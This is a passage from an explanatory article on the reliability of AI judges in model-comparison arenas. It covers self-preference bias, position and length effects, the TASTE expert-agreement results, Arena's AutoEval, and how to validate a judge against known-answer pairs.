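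A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, a possibility that Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) examine in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* This is a serious problem for Arena's comparison, which uses human votes as the standard. If a model correctly recognises that its own proof is sound, but voters can't tell, the model will look biased. Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) also point out that a judge often chooses its own wrong answer on questions it can't solve, but might have made the same mistake if another model had written that answer. They estimate that allowing for this could reduce the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%. The 70% figure is therefore a good reason not to let a model judge its own contests, but it isn't a precise measure of favouritism.

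AI judges are also sensitive to presentation. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University in which judges reversed their choices 28.6% of the time on average when only the presentation changed. The problem is not confined to old models like GPT-4o. Google's recent guidance on AI judges, described in Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), lists length, order and formatting among the things that can sway them.

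TASTE tests whether AI judges can match experts on questions that have no answer key. In August 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error is about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance, and the other models did no better than chance. Reversing the order of a pair changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort.

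Baig and colleagues also report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure comes from the same test, the model was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same prompt, as they do in an arena. This is probably because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, which judges were told not to focus on. In an ordinary chat, answering the prompt is a large part of what makes an answer good, so this weakness may matter less there. The labels are also opinions, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

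Arena's AutoEval, introduced in July 2026, uses a model trained on millions of votes to predict what voters would choose, rather than asking a general-purpose model which answer is better. It predicts voters' preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and can rank a new model in under an hour. In tests, it picked the higher-scoring of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were more than ten points apart. This is a good solution to a shortage of votes, but it can't help with a judge ceiling, because a model that perfectly imitates voters will overlook the same errors they do.

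Before using an AI judge, the evaluator should test it on pairs of answers where the better one is already known, showing each pair in both orders and excluding answers from the judge's own model family. The evaluator should also check that simple rules such as "choose the longer answer" or "choose the one on the left" score close to 50% on the same pairs before relying on the judge's score. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) describes a set of expert-labelled pairs on which two trivial rules scored 95.6% and 91.2%, so a judge could have scored above 90% without assessing quality.

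### When to keep the crowd vote

Crowd votes are still the right measure of what users like, provided that the voters resemble those users and ask similar questions. If these votes split evenly between two models, and independent checks show that both are accurate enough, a company can choose the cheaper one.

The arena with the tax questions could still use its visitors' votes in this way. Accountants would first identify the correct answers, and visitors would then choose between two of different lengths, knowing that both are correct. If visitors still prefer the longer answer, the preference is real and a good reason to write longer answers. If the preference disappears, they had been treating length as a sign of accuracy.
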